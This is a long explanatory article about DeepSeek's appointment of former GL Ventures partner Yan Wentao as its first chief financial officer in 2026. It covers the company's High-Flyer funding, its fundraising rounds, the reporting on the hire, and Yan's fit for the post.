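# DeepSeek's first chief financial officer: the appointment of Yan Wentao

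## What is DeepSeek, and why did it go three years without a finance chief?

DeepSeek is an artificial-intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that builds large language models, the software behind chatbots. In September 2026 it hired its first chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, who had been a partner at the venture-capital firm GL Ventures. Reuters reported the plan, citing two unnamed people, in a story AsiaOne ran as *China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO* (2026). About a week later, the business site 财经网 (Caijing) reported in *严文韬入职DeepSeek任CFO* (2026) that Yan had formally started.

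Anyone can download, run and alter DeepSeek's models for free. The company also runs a free chatbot app and charges other firms to connect their programs to its models through an application programming interface (API). Most people outside China first heard of DeepSeek in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. DeepSeek's claim to have built its assistant at a fraction of the usual cost set off a worldwide fall in technology shares, according to a Reuters profile carried by Fidelity, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. Within a week of R1's release, the app had more than 20 million daily users, according to 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech) in *DeepSeek CFO即将到岗，梁文锋终于还是捡起了芝麻* (2026). By June 2026 it had about 129 million monthly users, third among Chinese AI apps, behind ByteDance's Doubao with 382 million and Alibaba's Qianwen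 with 167 million.

### A hedge fund's research project

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, which invests clients' money using mathematical models instead of human judgement. Liang Wenfeng, who founded both companies, studied AI at Zhejiang University and started High-Flyer in 2015. By 2021 the fund managed 100 billion yuan and had spent heavily on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips companies use to train AI. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu Lili 于丽丽, 2023), Liang's first public interview, describes a computing cluster of 1,100 GPUs that cost about 200 million yuan and another, two years later, of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips that cost 1 billion yuan.

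Liang told Yu that quantitative investing alone would have needed only a few cards. The rest were bought out of curiosity about what AI could do. Acquaintances thought the chip-buying was a quirky hobby. In a Financial Times interview quoted by Fortune (2025), one business partner recalled "a very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who wanted 10,000 chips and could not explain why.

Sources differ on when DeepSeek was founded because the research group and the legal company were set up at different times. A separate article in Fortune (2025) recounts that High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and set up DeepSeek as an independent research group a month later. The legal company was established in Hangzhou in July 2023, according to Chinese registration records summarised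 in Exovera's *DeepSeek (深度求索)* (2025). In August the company changed its registered capital, the sum its owners commit on paper, to 10 million yuan. That is about a hundredth of what High-Flyer had spent on its second cluster, so registered capital is not a useful measure of the new company's resources.

High-Flyer funded DeepSeek from 2023 until early 2026. The amount is not public, but a few figures for the fund itself circulate in the Chinese press. In 2025 it reportedly managed about 70 billion yuan (some US$10 billion) and earned an average return of 56.6%, which made clients about 39.6 billion yuan. Top华人科创社, in *上市在即，高瓴创投90后合伙人或将出任DeepSeek CFO* (2026), credits these figures only to "market information". The 39.6 billion yuan figure is the product of the other two, so it was probably calculated from them rather than measured separately.

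Most of those gains belonged to clients. A hedge fund manager's income comes from fees, often around a fifth of the profit. At that rate, High-Flyer would have earned roughly 8 billion yuan in 2025 before its own costs, though its actual terms may differ. That is a lot of money for a research laboratory, but 2025 was exceptional and is a poor guide to other years. In January 2025, Fortune reported losses at High-Flyer after Chinese regulators tightened the rules on quantitative trading.

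### What a finance chief does

A chief financial officer (CFO), or finance chief, is responsible for a company's accounts, its financial controls (the checks that keep money from being lost or misused), its fundraising and its dealings with investors. The job grows when a company prepares for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, because it must then give outside shareholders regular and reliable figures. DeepSeek may list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies, according to Reuters' sources.

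Before an IPO, a company raises money privately, and each time it must agree with investors on what the business is worth. The pre-money valuation is the agreed worth before the new money arrives, and the post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money. Suppose a robot maker's owners and an investor agree on a pre-money valuation of 80 million yuan, and the investor puts in 20 million. The post-money valuation is 100 million yuan, and the investor owns 20% of the company. If the 80 million had been the post-money valuation, the same 20 million yuan would have bought 20 out of 80, or 25%.

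Chinese outlets usually give the post-money valuation for DeepSeek's first outside fundraising, in June 2026 (between 350 and 400 billion yuan, depending on the outlet), and the pre-money target for its second, about 500 billion. The two figures can be fairly compared because neither includes the second round's new money. The difference of 100 billion yuan or more is a rise in the value of shares that existed before that round.

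### No investors to answer to

DeepSeek did look for outside money at the start. Jay (2026), in *梁文锋CFO到位！投过智谱MiniMax*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, writes that the company approached venture capitalists in 2023 and that they all politely declined because they could see no route to a return. Jay gives no source for this. Liang's own words from May 2023 support the gist, though he did not say that every venture capitalist had refused. He told Yu that he was talking to various possible funders, and that many venture capitalists had doubts about paying for research because they needed to sell their stakes eventually and wanted products on the market soon. For a company that put research first, he said, "it's hard to get financing from VCs".

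Liang could afford the refusals because High-Flyer already had the chips and could fund the research. According to Yu's article, starting work on large models cost about 50 million yuan, plus roughly 10 million for each training run. When Yu asked where the research money would come from, Liang pointed to High-Flyer's research budget and said the fund could, if needed, redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan it gave to charity each year. He also said, when asked, that there probably wasn't a business case.

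One exchange in that interview suggests that precise accounting was not a priority. Yu observed that GPUs usually lose about 20% of their value each year. On a cluster that cost 1 billion yuan, that would be 200 million yuan in the first year, more than any other running cost they discussed. Liang replied that they had not worked it out exactly but that it shouldn't be so much, since old Nvidia cards still sold well second-hand. A listed company, by contrast, has to choose a rate of depreciation (the yearly loss of value that it charges against profit), apply it consistently and defend it to auditors.

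By July 2024, when Yu interviewed him again, Liang no longer spoke of looking for funders. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates the conversation. Yu asked about his financing plans and mentioned press reports that High-Flyer meant to spin DeepSeek off for an IPO. Liang said he had no plans to raise money in the short term. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said; the problem was the American ban on shipping advanced chips to China. He also doubted that more capital would help, arguing that if investment produced innovation, the big technology firms would already have all of it. He did not comment on the rumoured listing.

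Introducing the 2024 interview, Yu calls DeepSeek profitable. Liang himself claimed only that DeepSeek set its API prices a little above cost. DeepSeek published no accounts showing whether that small margin on customers' requests covers the salaries and computing time that go into the next model.

This background makes the lack of a CFO less odd than it sounds. The same man ran both DeepSeek and the fund that financed it. The company had some need for two of the duties Reuters lists for the post, financial controls and capital allocation, but it had no outside shareholders to talk to and owed disclosures to no one.

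Still, a lack of investors can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese rivals with plenty of them had the same gap. *梁文锋找了个“首席翻译官”* (2026), an article from the business outlet 字母榜 (Zimubang), describes three. Zhipu lost its CFO in May 2025 and had no clear successor when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax listed there a day later with its founder, already both chief executive and chief technology officer, also handling finance. Moonshot, which has not listed, registered a "head of finance" while its president handled the fundraising. In 字母榜's opinion, the cause is the newness of the business. A model developer has no steady revenue curve and no established way to value it, and conventional finance executives do not know how to assess one. The pattern is not limited to China. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, hired its first CFO in May 2024, about three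 years after its founding.

### The advertisement of February 2025

金融界 (JRJ), in *DeepSeek大动作！首任CFO到位，芯片大佬拟砸50亿入局* (2026), counts three years of vacancy, from the company's founding to Yan's arrival, while Jay counts a year and a half. Both are right, because DeepSeek had no CFO for three years but showed no public sign of wanting one until February 2025, a month after R1 made it famous.

That month DeepSeek advertised for a CFO and a vice-president of finance. The duties included "optimising the capital structure" and "advancing strategic financing", according to 钛媒体's *高瓴90后，成了梁文锋的CFO*. A company's capital structure is its mix of owners' money, investors' money and debt. A company with a single funder has little to optimise in that mix, so readers of the advertisement concluded that DeepSeek was about to raise money. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Seondoo Ambition" DeepSeek Launches Aggressive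 Talent Acquisition Effort* also mentioned the advertisement at the time, along with an opening for a chief operating officer.

字母榜 quotes a different job description, without giving its date. It called for an expert in accounting standards and tax policy, preferably a certified public accountant, who could build an end-to-end compliance and risk control system. Perhaps DeepSeek changed its mind between advertisements, or perhaps it wanted one person with both sets of skills. The difference matters for judging Yan, who is an investor by trade.

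There were other hints in early 2025 that DeepSeek was turning into a more ordinary business. It added "internet information services" to its registered business activities, and an analyst interviewed in Jiang's *AI start-up DeepSeek expands business scope in potential shift towards monetisation* saw this as a first step towards charging for its technology. In April, Rongzhong Finance's *Liang Wenfeng urgently seeks CFO, market speculation or open financing* (2025) noted that DeepSeek was advertising finance posts for the first time, from finance director up to CFO, which suggests that it had hardly any finance department for a CFO to run.

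No fundraising followed. Rongzhong Finance reported that Liang was in no hurry because he worried that outside investors would interfere in the company's decisions. This is second-hand, but it fits what he had told Yu about investors who want products quickly, and the terms he later obtained from the investors he accepted. Meanwhile, staff with professional finance backgrounds reportedly handled the money, though Jay repeats this as hearsay and names nobody. It is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess that they were High-Flyer's own finance staff, since Liang had said in 2023 that the fund would lend DeepSeek people while it was short of them. DeepSeek's website still listed the CFO vacancy in June 2026.

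### What changed by 2026

By then High-Flyer's money was no longer enough. Computing had become much more expensive, and Xiaomi, Tencent and ByteDance had each hired away prominent researchers. DeepSeek could offer its staff share options, but no outside investor had ever bought in, so nobody could say what the options were worth.

The company began its first outside fundraising in April 2026, according to NextFin News' *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026). The round closed in June at about 51 billion yuan, more than six times the rough estimate above of High-Flyer's fees for a very good year. Jay says Liang resumed the search for a CFO in July.

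## How was Yan Wentao chosen, and how certain is the appointment?

The 2026 search became public late on 25 June, shortly after DeepSeek closed its first funding round, when it posted openings on several social-media platforms for jobs ranging from core AI systems to administration. The company planned to at least double the size of every department, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Plans Major Hiring Spree After $7.4 Billion Funding Round* (2026).

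According to 字母榜, DeepSeek's website listed two kinds of finance job: "CFO / finance director / accounting" and "cashier", the person who handles a company's payments. The first listing covered both the executive who would deal with investors and the accountants who would keep the books. DeepSeek seems to have been recruiting a whole finance department without having decided how senior its first members would be.

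Some later articles say the search restarted in July, which looks like a small misreading. ifeng Tech wrote only that word of a restarted search first got around in July. A day later, Jay restated this as DeepSeek restarting its recruitment that month. The job was already listed in June, so July is probably when venture capitalists heard about it.

### The candidates

Young partners at several leading venture-capital firms had competed for the post over the previous two months, according to *梁文锋招到CFO* (2026), a 14 September article from 投资界, the news service of Zero2IPO, which tracks Chinese venture capital. ifeng Tech named three firms the same day: 5Y Capital, HongShan (formerly Sequoia's Chinese arm) and Dragonball Capital, which belongs to the delivery company Meituan. One of ifeng Tech's sources said that people in charge at all three had talked to Liang about the job. Neither outlet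 named a candidate other than Yan or reported that Liang had made anyone else an offer.

These two descriptions don't quite match. The Chinese word that ifeng Tech used, 负责人, can mean the head of a firm or just the person responsible for part of it. Jay took it to mean the head of a firm and joked about bosses with tens of billions of yuan under management queueing for an interview at a start-up. 字母榜 merged the two accounts, treating the "young partners" and the "people in charge" as the same group, which may well be right, though nobody has shown it.

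Several people in the industry told ifeng Tech that the candidates applied as a pretext for a conversation with Liang, and perhaps for an early look at a chance to invest. This is outsiders' opinion, but the timing makes it plausible. DeepSeek was negotiating its second funding round over the same weeks, and investor demand twice pushed up the amount it set out to raise, according to 第一财经 (Yicai), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (2026).

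Dragonball did invest, and it holds about 2.87% of the partnership through which the second-round investors own their shares. At the round's reported size, that stake would be roughly 3 billion yuan. Yicai's article names most of the partnership's 31 new partners, and neither 5Y nor HongShan is among those named. This is weak evidence about motives, since a partner could sincerely want the job while the firm wanted shares, and Dragonball might have invested anyway.

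Apart from the qualifications in DeepSeek's own advertisement, the only reported selection criterion is Liang's preference about age. A person close to DeepSeek told ifeng Tech that Liang hoped the CFO would be a "90后", someone born in the 1990s and so no older than 36 in 2026. Yan was born in 1991, so he fits this preference but is near the older end of the range. Jay, 字母榜 and 金融界 carry the same story, but their versions all seem to go back to ifeng Tech's one unnamed source, so they probably don't confirm it independently.

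No outlet gives Liang's reason, and the word "hoped" suggests a preference more than a rule. Even that preference would have favoured investors, because few people in their mid-thirties have run a large company's finances, while venture-capital firms do make people partners at that age.

Investors who leave for a company usually join one that their firm has backed, according to 投资界. For example, Xue Zizhao, the first person at Hillhouse to make contact with MiniMax, joined that company in 2023 to handle its fundraising. Yan's case is different because Hillhouse, the parent of his firm GL Ventures, has no stake in DeepSeek, according to the Reuters story that AsiaOne ran. This rules out the explanation that a shareholder put its own man in charge of the money. It does not support 字母榜's conclusion that Liang hired Yan purely for his ability, since no one has reported how Liang compared the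 candidates.

### The first reports

投资界 reported in September, on the day Yan's name came out, that people in venture capital had been saying for a month that DeepSeek's CFO would come from Hillhouse and would most likely be Yan. That puts the start of the rumour in mid-August, though the date is approximate because it is based on recollection. If it is right, the talk began about three weeks after Yan's last known public appearance, when he spoke as an investor at an investment conference in July.

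The earliest report to name Yan seems to have come from Top华人科创社, a self-published media account, at 10:49 a.m. on Monday 14 September. It said it had "learned" that Yan might become CFO and, barring surprises, would start soon. It did not describe its sources.

Three outlets with reporting of their own followed within a day:

- 投资界's article was out by 14:34 that afternoon. It had asked around, and its finding was that the position was not yet completely filled but that many people in the trade already took Yan's appointment for granted.
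- ifeng Tech published at 17:52, citing several independent sources. They said Yan was the closest to being the final choice and was already going through the formalities of leaving his firm.
- Reuters cited two people with knowledge of the matter who were not authorised to speak publicly. AsiaOne carried the story at 10:18 the next morning.

Much of the other coverage drew on these reports. 智东西's *曝DeepSeek来了位90后CFO*, from the afternoon of the 14th, repeats Top华人科创社 and adds a tip that Yan had begun resigning, with the caution "if this is true". That evening DoNews, a technology news site, condensed ifeng Tech's article. A search for the news on 15 September would have found a dozen or so confirmations, most of them copies.

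The three may not be fully independent. They had seen some of each other's work, since ifeng Tech mentions Top华人科创社's report and Reuters took Yan's year of birth from Zero2IPO. Their sources may overlap too. People in Chinese venture capital, a small field, had been gossiping about the job for weeks, so several of them could honestly confirm a story they had all heard from the same person.

Reuters' report is the strongest of the three because it specifies how many people it relied on, what they knew and why they would not be named. ifeng Tech's detail about the resignation adds support for the appointment because it concerns Hillhouse, not DeepSeek, and so may have come from Hillhouse's side.

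None of these reports described a completed appointment, though several headlines did. AsiaOne used "hires" in its headline but "plans to hire" in its first sentence. Jay wrote in the headline that Liang's CFO was in place, but opened the article by saying that he may really be coming. 投资界 used a headline meaning "Liang Wenfeng has found a CFO", but described the position in the text as not quite filled. Hess (2026), in *DeepSeek to hire its first CFO as it aims for public listing*, was more careful on 16 September and wrote "if the appointment takes place". Claims that the appointment happened on 14 or 15 September are probably based only on the headlines.

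### Did he start?

The evidence that Yan took up the job is weaker than the evidence that DeepSeek planned to hire him. It comes mainly from one report on 23 September, in which 21财经, the online service of the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald, said he had formally joined as CFO.

钛媒体 relayed this at 12:36 that day, the news agency 财联社 (Cailianshe) at 14:28 and 财经网 at 15:34. All three credit 21财经 and share most of their wording, including a phrase about the "general" whom Liang had picked, so they count as one report.

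This newspaper may have got the story because Yan once worked there. Jay found articles from 2013 by an intern reporter on its technology pages called Yan Wentao, who had studied at the same university as the new CFO and gone into the same line of work. Jay believes they are the same person. If so, the paper may have had more direct access to him than its rivals did, which would make its report more reliable, but this is a guess.

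At 15:38 the same afternoon, 东方财富 (Eastmoney) posted an article by 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily) that reported the same news without citing a source. The article has material that the short relays lack, including Yan's remarks at the July conference. But its sentence about the appointment is almost word for word the same as theirs, so although it may be a separate confirmation, it is safer not to count it as one.

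The date usually given for Yan's first day, 21 September, has the weakest support of all. It appears in the 金融界 article of 24 September, again without a source. The date is plausible because it was a Monday, one week after the first reports and two days before 21财经 published. If it is correct, DeepSeek filled the post 88 days after its June recruitment drive. The evidence supports nothing more precise than "late September", which is how Yicai dated the appointment on 19 November. Yicai stated the appointment as fact in an article about DeepSeek's shareholders. It gave no new evidence, but by then anyone who knew the reports were wrong had had two months to object.

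### What the parties have said

As of early December 2026, no on-the-record comment from DeepSeek, Hillhouse or Yan has been reported, nor has any public appearance by Yan as DeepSeek's finance chief. DeepSeek and Hillhouse did not immediately respond to Reuters, which could not reach Yan. DeepSeek had also not replied to ifeng Tech when the outlet published its story.

DeepSeek's silence about Yan is weak evidence against the appointment. Such silence would be a warning sign at many companies, which normally announce a new CFO, but DeepSeek stays silent even about things that are true. ifeng Tech observed in September that the company had never spoken about its plans for an IPO. In November it had still not commented on the size and terms of its second funding round, even though the new investors were by then listed in the public company register.

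The register offers little evidence about Yan's appointment. The changes Yicai describes concern DeepSeek's capital and shareholders, not its managers, and a finance chief who is not a director may not appear in such a record. The first document to confirm or disprove the appointment will probably be a listing prospectus, which has to name a company's senior managers.

Even so, the appointment is very likely real. Two people told Reuters in advance that DeepSeek planned to hire Yan, and several sources told ifeng Tech that he was the most likely choice. A national business newspaper then reported that he had arrived, and no denial has surfaced in the ten weeks since. If the reports were wrong, Hillhouse would have let the press say all that time that one of its partners had left. The exact starting date is doubtful, and the account of how Liang chose among the candidates rests on a few anonymous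 remarks.

Some reports also contain smaller mistakes. The summary attached to 投资界's article on the business site Huxiu dates the news to September 2025, a year too early. Other accounts wrongly describe Yan as a Wall Street veteran. Chinese outlets report that he worked at Tencent's investment arm, then the investment firm H Capital, then GL Ventures, and they mention no Wall Street bank or fund.

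## What does Yan Wentao bring to the job, and what does he lack?

Yan has spent his whole known career, thirteen years, picking companies to invest in. He should know how investors value an AI developer, and he has seen several businesses go public from a shareholder's side. No published account of his career includes a job keeping a company's books or running its financial controls.

### From Fudan to GL Ventures

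Yan was born in 1991 and studied at Fudan University in Shanghai. Between 2013 and 2020 he worked at Tencent's investment arm and then at H Capital, according to the summary in 财经网. 金融界 reports that he joined GL Ventures in 2020 and made partner shortly before he left.

GL Ventures is the venture-capital arm of Hillhouse Investment, a firm that Zhang Lei founded and that invests in technology, biotech and consumer businesses, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne. Jay describes GL Ventures as a separate brand of roughly 10 billion yuan that makes its own decisions and specialises in young technology companies. Firms like this raise money from clients, buy minority stakes in start-ups and profit when they sell, often after an IPO. A partner finds the companies, makes the case for them to colleagues and negotiates the price. Yan has therefore probably read many companies' accounts, but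 as a buyer checking work that others had done.

Reuters reported that Hillhouse holds no DeepSeek shares, and 每日经济新闻 reported that Yan did not invest in DeepSeek while at Hillhouse. So he joined without the inside knowledge of DeepSeek's finances that a shareholder might have had.

Yan's degree was reportedly in environmental science and engineering, but this is uncertain. Jay found the subject in an old article in 新民晚报, a Shanghai evening newspaper, about a Fudan student called Yan Wentao, and took him to be the same man. 金融界 gave the same subject nine days after Jay published it, without citing a source. The match is good, since the student was 19 in his second year, which fits someone born in 1991 who graduated in 2013, and he also went into internet investing afterwards. But it is still an inference from a name, a university and some dates, and Yan has not confirmed it.

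If Jay is right, Yan has run a business once. The student started Fido, a campus discount scheme that used a website, a phone newsletter and physical cards. At its peak, it had more than 100 merchants, served 14 Shanghai universities and earned over 10,000 yuan a month. It raised some outside money and later failed. The student then interned at the consultancies Boston Consulting Group and Roland Berger. This record shows enterprise, but it is little evidence of whether he can run the finances of a company raising tens of billions of yuan.

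Yan has not explained why he gave up investing soon after being promoted to partner, but the industry was shrinking. By mid-October 2026, more than 500 Chinese private-equity and venture-capital managers had cancelled their registrations that year and only 41 new ones had registered, according to figures in *AI浪潮下，投资人开始转型去创业*, an article in Securities Times (证券时报). The article presents Yan as one of several investors who have gone to work inside technology companies. Another, Fang Zhenghao, who left to found a quantum-computing company, thinks returns are narrowing for most investment firms, except perhaps those that buy in very early or very late.

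### What he invested in

Chinese outlets credit Yan with six investments:

- ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the chatbot Doubao
- Xiaohongshu, a social-media app known abroad as RedNote
- J&T Express, a courier company
- Webull, an online stockbroker
- Zhipu and MiniMax, which develop large language models

The same six names appear in 财经网, 字母榜, 金融界 and Top华人科创社, so the list probably comes from one source, perhaps a biography his firm gave to the trade press.

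Reports usually say that Yan "took part in" these deals, as 证券时报's July 2026 article *逐浪科技把握未来 70后、80后、90后三代VC复盘心路历程* does. That could mean finding the company, negotiating the terms, checking the figures as a junior colleague or sitting on the committee that approved the purchase. The reports do not describe his exact role in any of the six deals, or how much money was involved. Only Jay links the deals to an employer, placing all six in Yan's years at GL Ventures.

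According to both 字母榜 and Jay, Xue Zizhao was the first investor at Hillhouse to contact MiniMax, so Yan did not discover the company for the firm, whatever he did later. Several headlines nevertheless described Yan as the man who had backed all of Liang's rivals.

A list of "representative" investments also leaves out the failures that every venture investor has, and without them nobody can tell how good Yan's judgement has been. Two industry rankings of young investors included him in 2025, but such rankings draw on much the same public record.

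Four of the six companies have since gone public: J&T, Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong, and Webull on Nasdaq. Yan has therefore had a chance to see what a listing demands of a young company. None of the four listed first in mainland China, where DeepSeek plans to list. Zhipu and MiniMax are now pursuing STAR Market listings, according to 金融界, and he may have followed the early stages of those. His experience with dollar funds is of limited use for selling shares in Shanghai, in yuan, mostly to domestic buyers. 字母榜 argues that this experience is valuable because Chinese model developers want to expand abroad, which may be true later.

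### His remarks in July 2026

Yan rarely speaks in public, with the exception of a panel at an investment conference in Shenzhen on 24 July 2026, where investors born in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s compared their experiences. 证券时报's *70后守周期、80后接浪潮、90后探前沿！深圳这场大会，看懂中国创投新变局* reports that he told the audience technology investing means finding the biggest technical question of the era and then the people who can answer it. He said he had been studying large models since 2020 and turned in 2023 to embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines. He moved early, he said, because the best time to invest in each wave is very short, and anyone who misses it will struggle to make money.

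He also argued that when a technology is moving fast and attracting attention, investors should focus on the technology itself, its practical uses and the company's long-term competitiveness. He thought some popular sectors were already expensive and that investors should look for what came next.

These are conventional views for a venture capitalist, and Jay calls them familiar advice. The date is the most useful detail because, if Yan remembers it correctly, he was following large models two years before ChatGPT made them famous. That would make it easier for him to talk to DeepSeek's researchers about what they want to spend money on. He did not discuss accounting, costs or controls, but a speaker on an investors' panel would not be expected to.

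Two months later he joined one of the most expensive private companies in one of the most popular sectors. Taking a job at DeepSeek is a different decision from buying its shares at 500 billion yuan, so this is less inconsistent than it sounds. The two decisions are more alike if his pay includes share options, but no outlet has reported his terms.

### The case for a dealmaker

One of DeepSeek's two known job descriptions, an advertisement from February 2025, emphasized financing, which is close to Yan's previous work. The other, an undated one quoted by 字母榜, emphasized accounting, tax and compliance, and listed a certified public accountant as preferred. Yan has no known accounting qualification, and 字母榜 states that he has never been a finance officer.

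Top华人科创社 argues for hiring him anyway. DeepSeek needs to buy chips, build data centres and compete for researchers, so its finance chief has to understand fundraising, shareholders, public markets and where a fast-growing technology company should put its money. A young partner from a leading investment firm may understand these things better than a traditional finance executive. 字母榜 similarly describes the job as translation, in the sense of explaining a technology to people who might pay for it.

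Top华人科创社 supports its argument with two other investors who moved into technology companies, but they are weak evidence for it. Dai Lidan left the venture firm Capital Today in 2024 to build an investment team at Xiaohongshu. ByteDance hired Jiang Kai, formerly of the American investment firm Coatue, in September 2026 to run its financial investments from Hong Kong. Both report to a CFO, so their moves show that technology companies want experienced investors to make investments, but not that they want them to run the finance department.

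Chao Guang, who left a large investment firm in 2024 to build a robotic tennis-ball machine, offers better support. He told 证券时报 that former investors are good at judging markets and defining products, and that they pay unusually close attention to how a company uses its money, which founders often neglect. As a former investor, Chao has an interest in believing this, but attention to spending would be valuable at DeepSeek, where the largest decisions are about how much computing power to buy and when.

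### The case for an accountant

Jay, who is enthusiastic about Yan, concedes that being CFO of a listed company is a separate skill. The job involves disclosure, corporate governance, regulators and small shareholders, and DeepSeek could not adopt a ready-made system for any of these from High-Flyer. DeepSeek also had hardly any finance department of its own in 2025, and it has to build one quickly enough to produce audited accounts for a listing application.

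As far as anyone has reported, Yan has never had to judge whether a company's reporting is good enough for it to list. Sarah Friar, the CFO of ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, made that judgement in May 2026. She privately recommended postponing its IPO until 2027 because the company did not yet meet the strict reporting standards for listed companies, according to 字母榜. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had wanted to list as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. To give such a warning, a finance chief needs firsthand knowledge of adequate reporting and a founder who will listen. At DeepSeek, Yan would have to give it to the man who controls the company and has just hired him.

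DeepSeek also doesn't seem to have much trouble finding investors. Demand had already pushed up the size of its second round, and the company turned some investors away. By the time Yan arrived in late September, one person close to the deal expected the money to come in during October, according to 金融界. He may have helped close the round, but he probably had little part in designing it.

The case for a dealmaker was therefore stronger in the spring, before DeepSeek had raised any outside money, than by the autumn. Over the following year, the company most needs reliable accounts. A persuasive finance chief could help get a better price for the shares, but only after the application has passed review.

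### Could a deputy fill the gap?

Companies often deal with this problem by splitting the work between the CFO and a finance director. The finance director closes the books each month, chooses accounting policies and works with the auditors, while the CFO negotiates with investors, plans spending and answers to the board. The finance director has an accounting qualification and, ideally, has already taken a company through a mainland listing.

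DeepSeek may have had this in mind, since it advertised for accountants and a finance chief at the same time in June 2026. Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi chatbot, divides the work similarly, with Song Sijia as its registered head of finance. No outlet had reported the name of a finance director at DeepSeek by early December 2026.

A strong deputy would make up for most of the technical knowledge Yan lacks, but Yan would still be responsible for the figures and would need to notice his own department's mistakes. His thirteen years of examining other companies' accounts should help with that. Managing people may be harder, since 字母榜 describes him as having no management experience. The same article suggests that his age will help him fit in, because most of DeepSeek's staff were also born in the 1990s.

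### Ties to DeepSeek's rivals

Yan's past work with Zhipu and MiniMax could create a conflict of interest, because both companies compete directly with DeepSeek for customers and all three want to sell shares on the same exchange.

One is confidential information, since investors in a private company can see its costs, forecasts and large contracts. Whatever Yan saw at Zhipu and MiniMax is losing its value, because both companies have published accounts since listing in January 2026 and the cost of training and running models changes within months. ByteDance is a more delicate case because it is still private, so its costs and forecasts stay confidential. If Jay is right that Yan handled the ByteDance investment at GL Ventures, Yan worked on it in 2020 or later, but no outlet has reported how much he learned about ByteDance's AI business.

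The other is money. Partners in venture-capital firms usually receive carried interest, a share of a fund's profits that the firm pays out over several years as it sells its holdings. Some partners keep part of this after they leave. If Yan kept a share in a fund that still owns Zhipu or MiniMax stock, he would gain when a DeepSeek competitor did well. The reports on his move do not mention whether he has such a share.

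Yan's only reported outside position is a seat on the board of 它石智航 (TARS), an embodied-AI company. Jay found his name on its list of directors in September 2026. Yan may have given up the seat since, because an investor's board seat normally belongs to the investment firm and passes to a colleague when a partner leaves.

None of this would normally stop someone from becoming a finance chief. People who know an industry well enough to be useful have usually worked with its other companies, and the standard remedies are to disclose the interests, sell them or stay out of certain decisions. A STAR Market prospectus has to list senior managers' outside posts and investments, so if DeepSeek applies, any that Yan has should become public.

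### Finance hires at other AI companies

Other AI developers have also recruited from investment firms, but mostly under a different title. The table uses dates from 字母榜, as of mid-September 2026. A confidential filing is a draft that the American securities regulator reviews before the public can see it.

| Company | Executive | Earlier work | Role | Progress towards a listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
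| MiniMax | Xue Zizhao | Investor at Hillhouse | Vice-president for investment and financing, from 2023; also joint company secretary | Listed in Hong Kong, 9 January 2026 |
| Moonshot | Zhang Yutong | Managing partner at GSR Ventures | Joined April 2024; president from December 2025 | Converted to a joint-stock company, July 2026 |
| Zhipu | Peng Jianbiao | Deal-advisory partner at KPMG; CFO of a data company | CFO, May 2023 to May 2025 | Listed in Hong Kong, 8 January 2026 |
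| Anthropic | Krishna Rao | Corporate development at Airbnb; CFO of two companies | CFO from May 2024 | Filed confidentially, 1 June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Sarah Friar | CFO of Square; chief executive of Nextdoor | CFO from 2024 | Filed confidentially, June 2026 |

Xue's background is closest to Yan's. MiniMax gave him fundraising and some of a company secretary's formal duties, but left its finances with the founder. Zhang Yutong also handled fundraising without being the registered head of finance. DeepSeek has gone further than either company by making a venture capitalist its CFO.

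字母榜 groups Yan with Friar and Rao because all three understand deals better than bookkeeping. The comparison makes Yan look more experienced than he is, because Friar and Rao had both been CFOs before they took that job at an AI company. Friar spent six years as CFO of Square, a payments company, and then took the social network Nextdoor public as its chief executive. Rao worked on Airbnb's listing and was CFO of the healthcare-payments company Cedar and of Fanatics Commerce, which sells sports merchandise.

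Zhang Yuan is a closer precedent, though outside AI. He left Hillhouse in 2023 to become CFO of Mixue, a chain of cheap ice-cream and tea shops, and became its chief executive in March 2026, according to Jay. Mixue listed in Hong Kong in March 2025, so at least one former Hillhouse investor has been CFO through an IPO. But Mixue was a profitable business with thousands of shops, which makes its accounts much easier to explain to the public than DeepSeek's.

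### Does hiring a CFO predict a listing?

Academic research on start-ups is only indirectly relevant. *Venture Capital and the Professionalization of Start-Up Firms* (Hellmann and Puri, 2002) studied about 170 young technology companies in Silicon Valley. Those with venture capital were more likely to adopt share-option plans and hire a head of marketing. They also replaced their founders with outside chief executives more often and sooner.

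DeepSeek's first outside round closed in June 2026 and its first CFO started about three months later, which fits the pattern of companies becoming more conventional once they take investors' money. But the study compared companies with and without venture capital, and did not test whether hiring a finance chief makes a listing more likely. DeepSeek's investors also reportedly have no votes, so they had less power to insist on a professional manager than a typical Silicon Valley backer would have.

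The companies in the table suggest that having a CFO is only loosely linked to going public. Zhipu and MiniMax both went public without one, and Zhipu's CFO had left only about a month after the company began preparing for a mainland listing. OpenAI has had an experienced CFO since 2024, yet Altman told Fortune in September 2026 that it would not list that year, citing the state of AI safety. Yan's appointment is good evidence that DeepSeek wants to be able to list, but it does little to show whether or when it will.

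A comparison with the finance chiefs of Anthropic and OpenAI gives some sense of how tight the schedule is. Rao had been at Anthropic for about 25 months when the company filed its draft, and Friar had been at OpenAI for about two years. DeepSeek is reportedly aiming to list in 2027. If it does, Yan will have had at most about 15 months in his first job as a finance chief.

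## Who has invested in DeepSeek, and who controls it?

When Yan started in September 2026, DeepSeek already had nine outside investors and was taking on about twenty more. Together, these investors now own about a quarter of the company. Liang and a partnership he mostly owns hold the rest, and he controls nearly all the votes.

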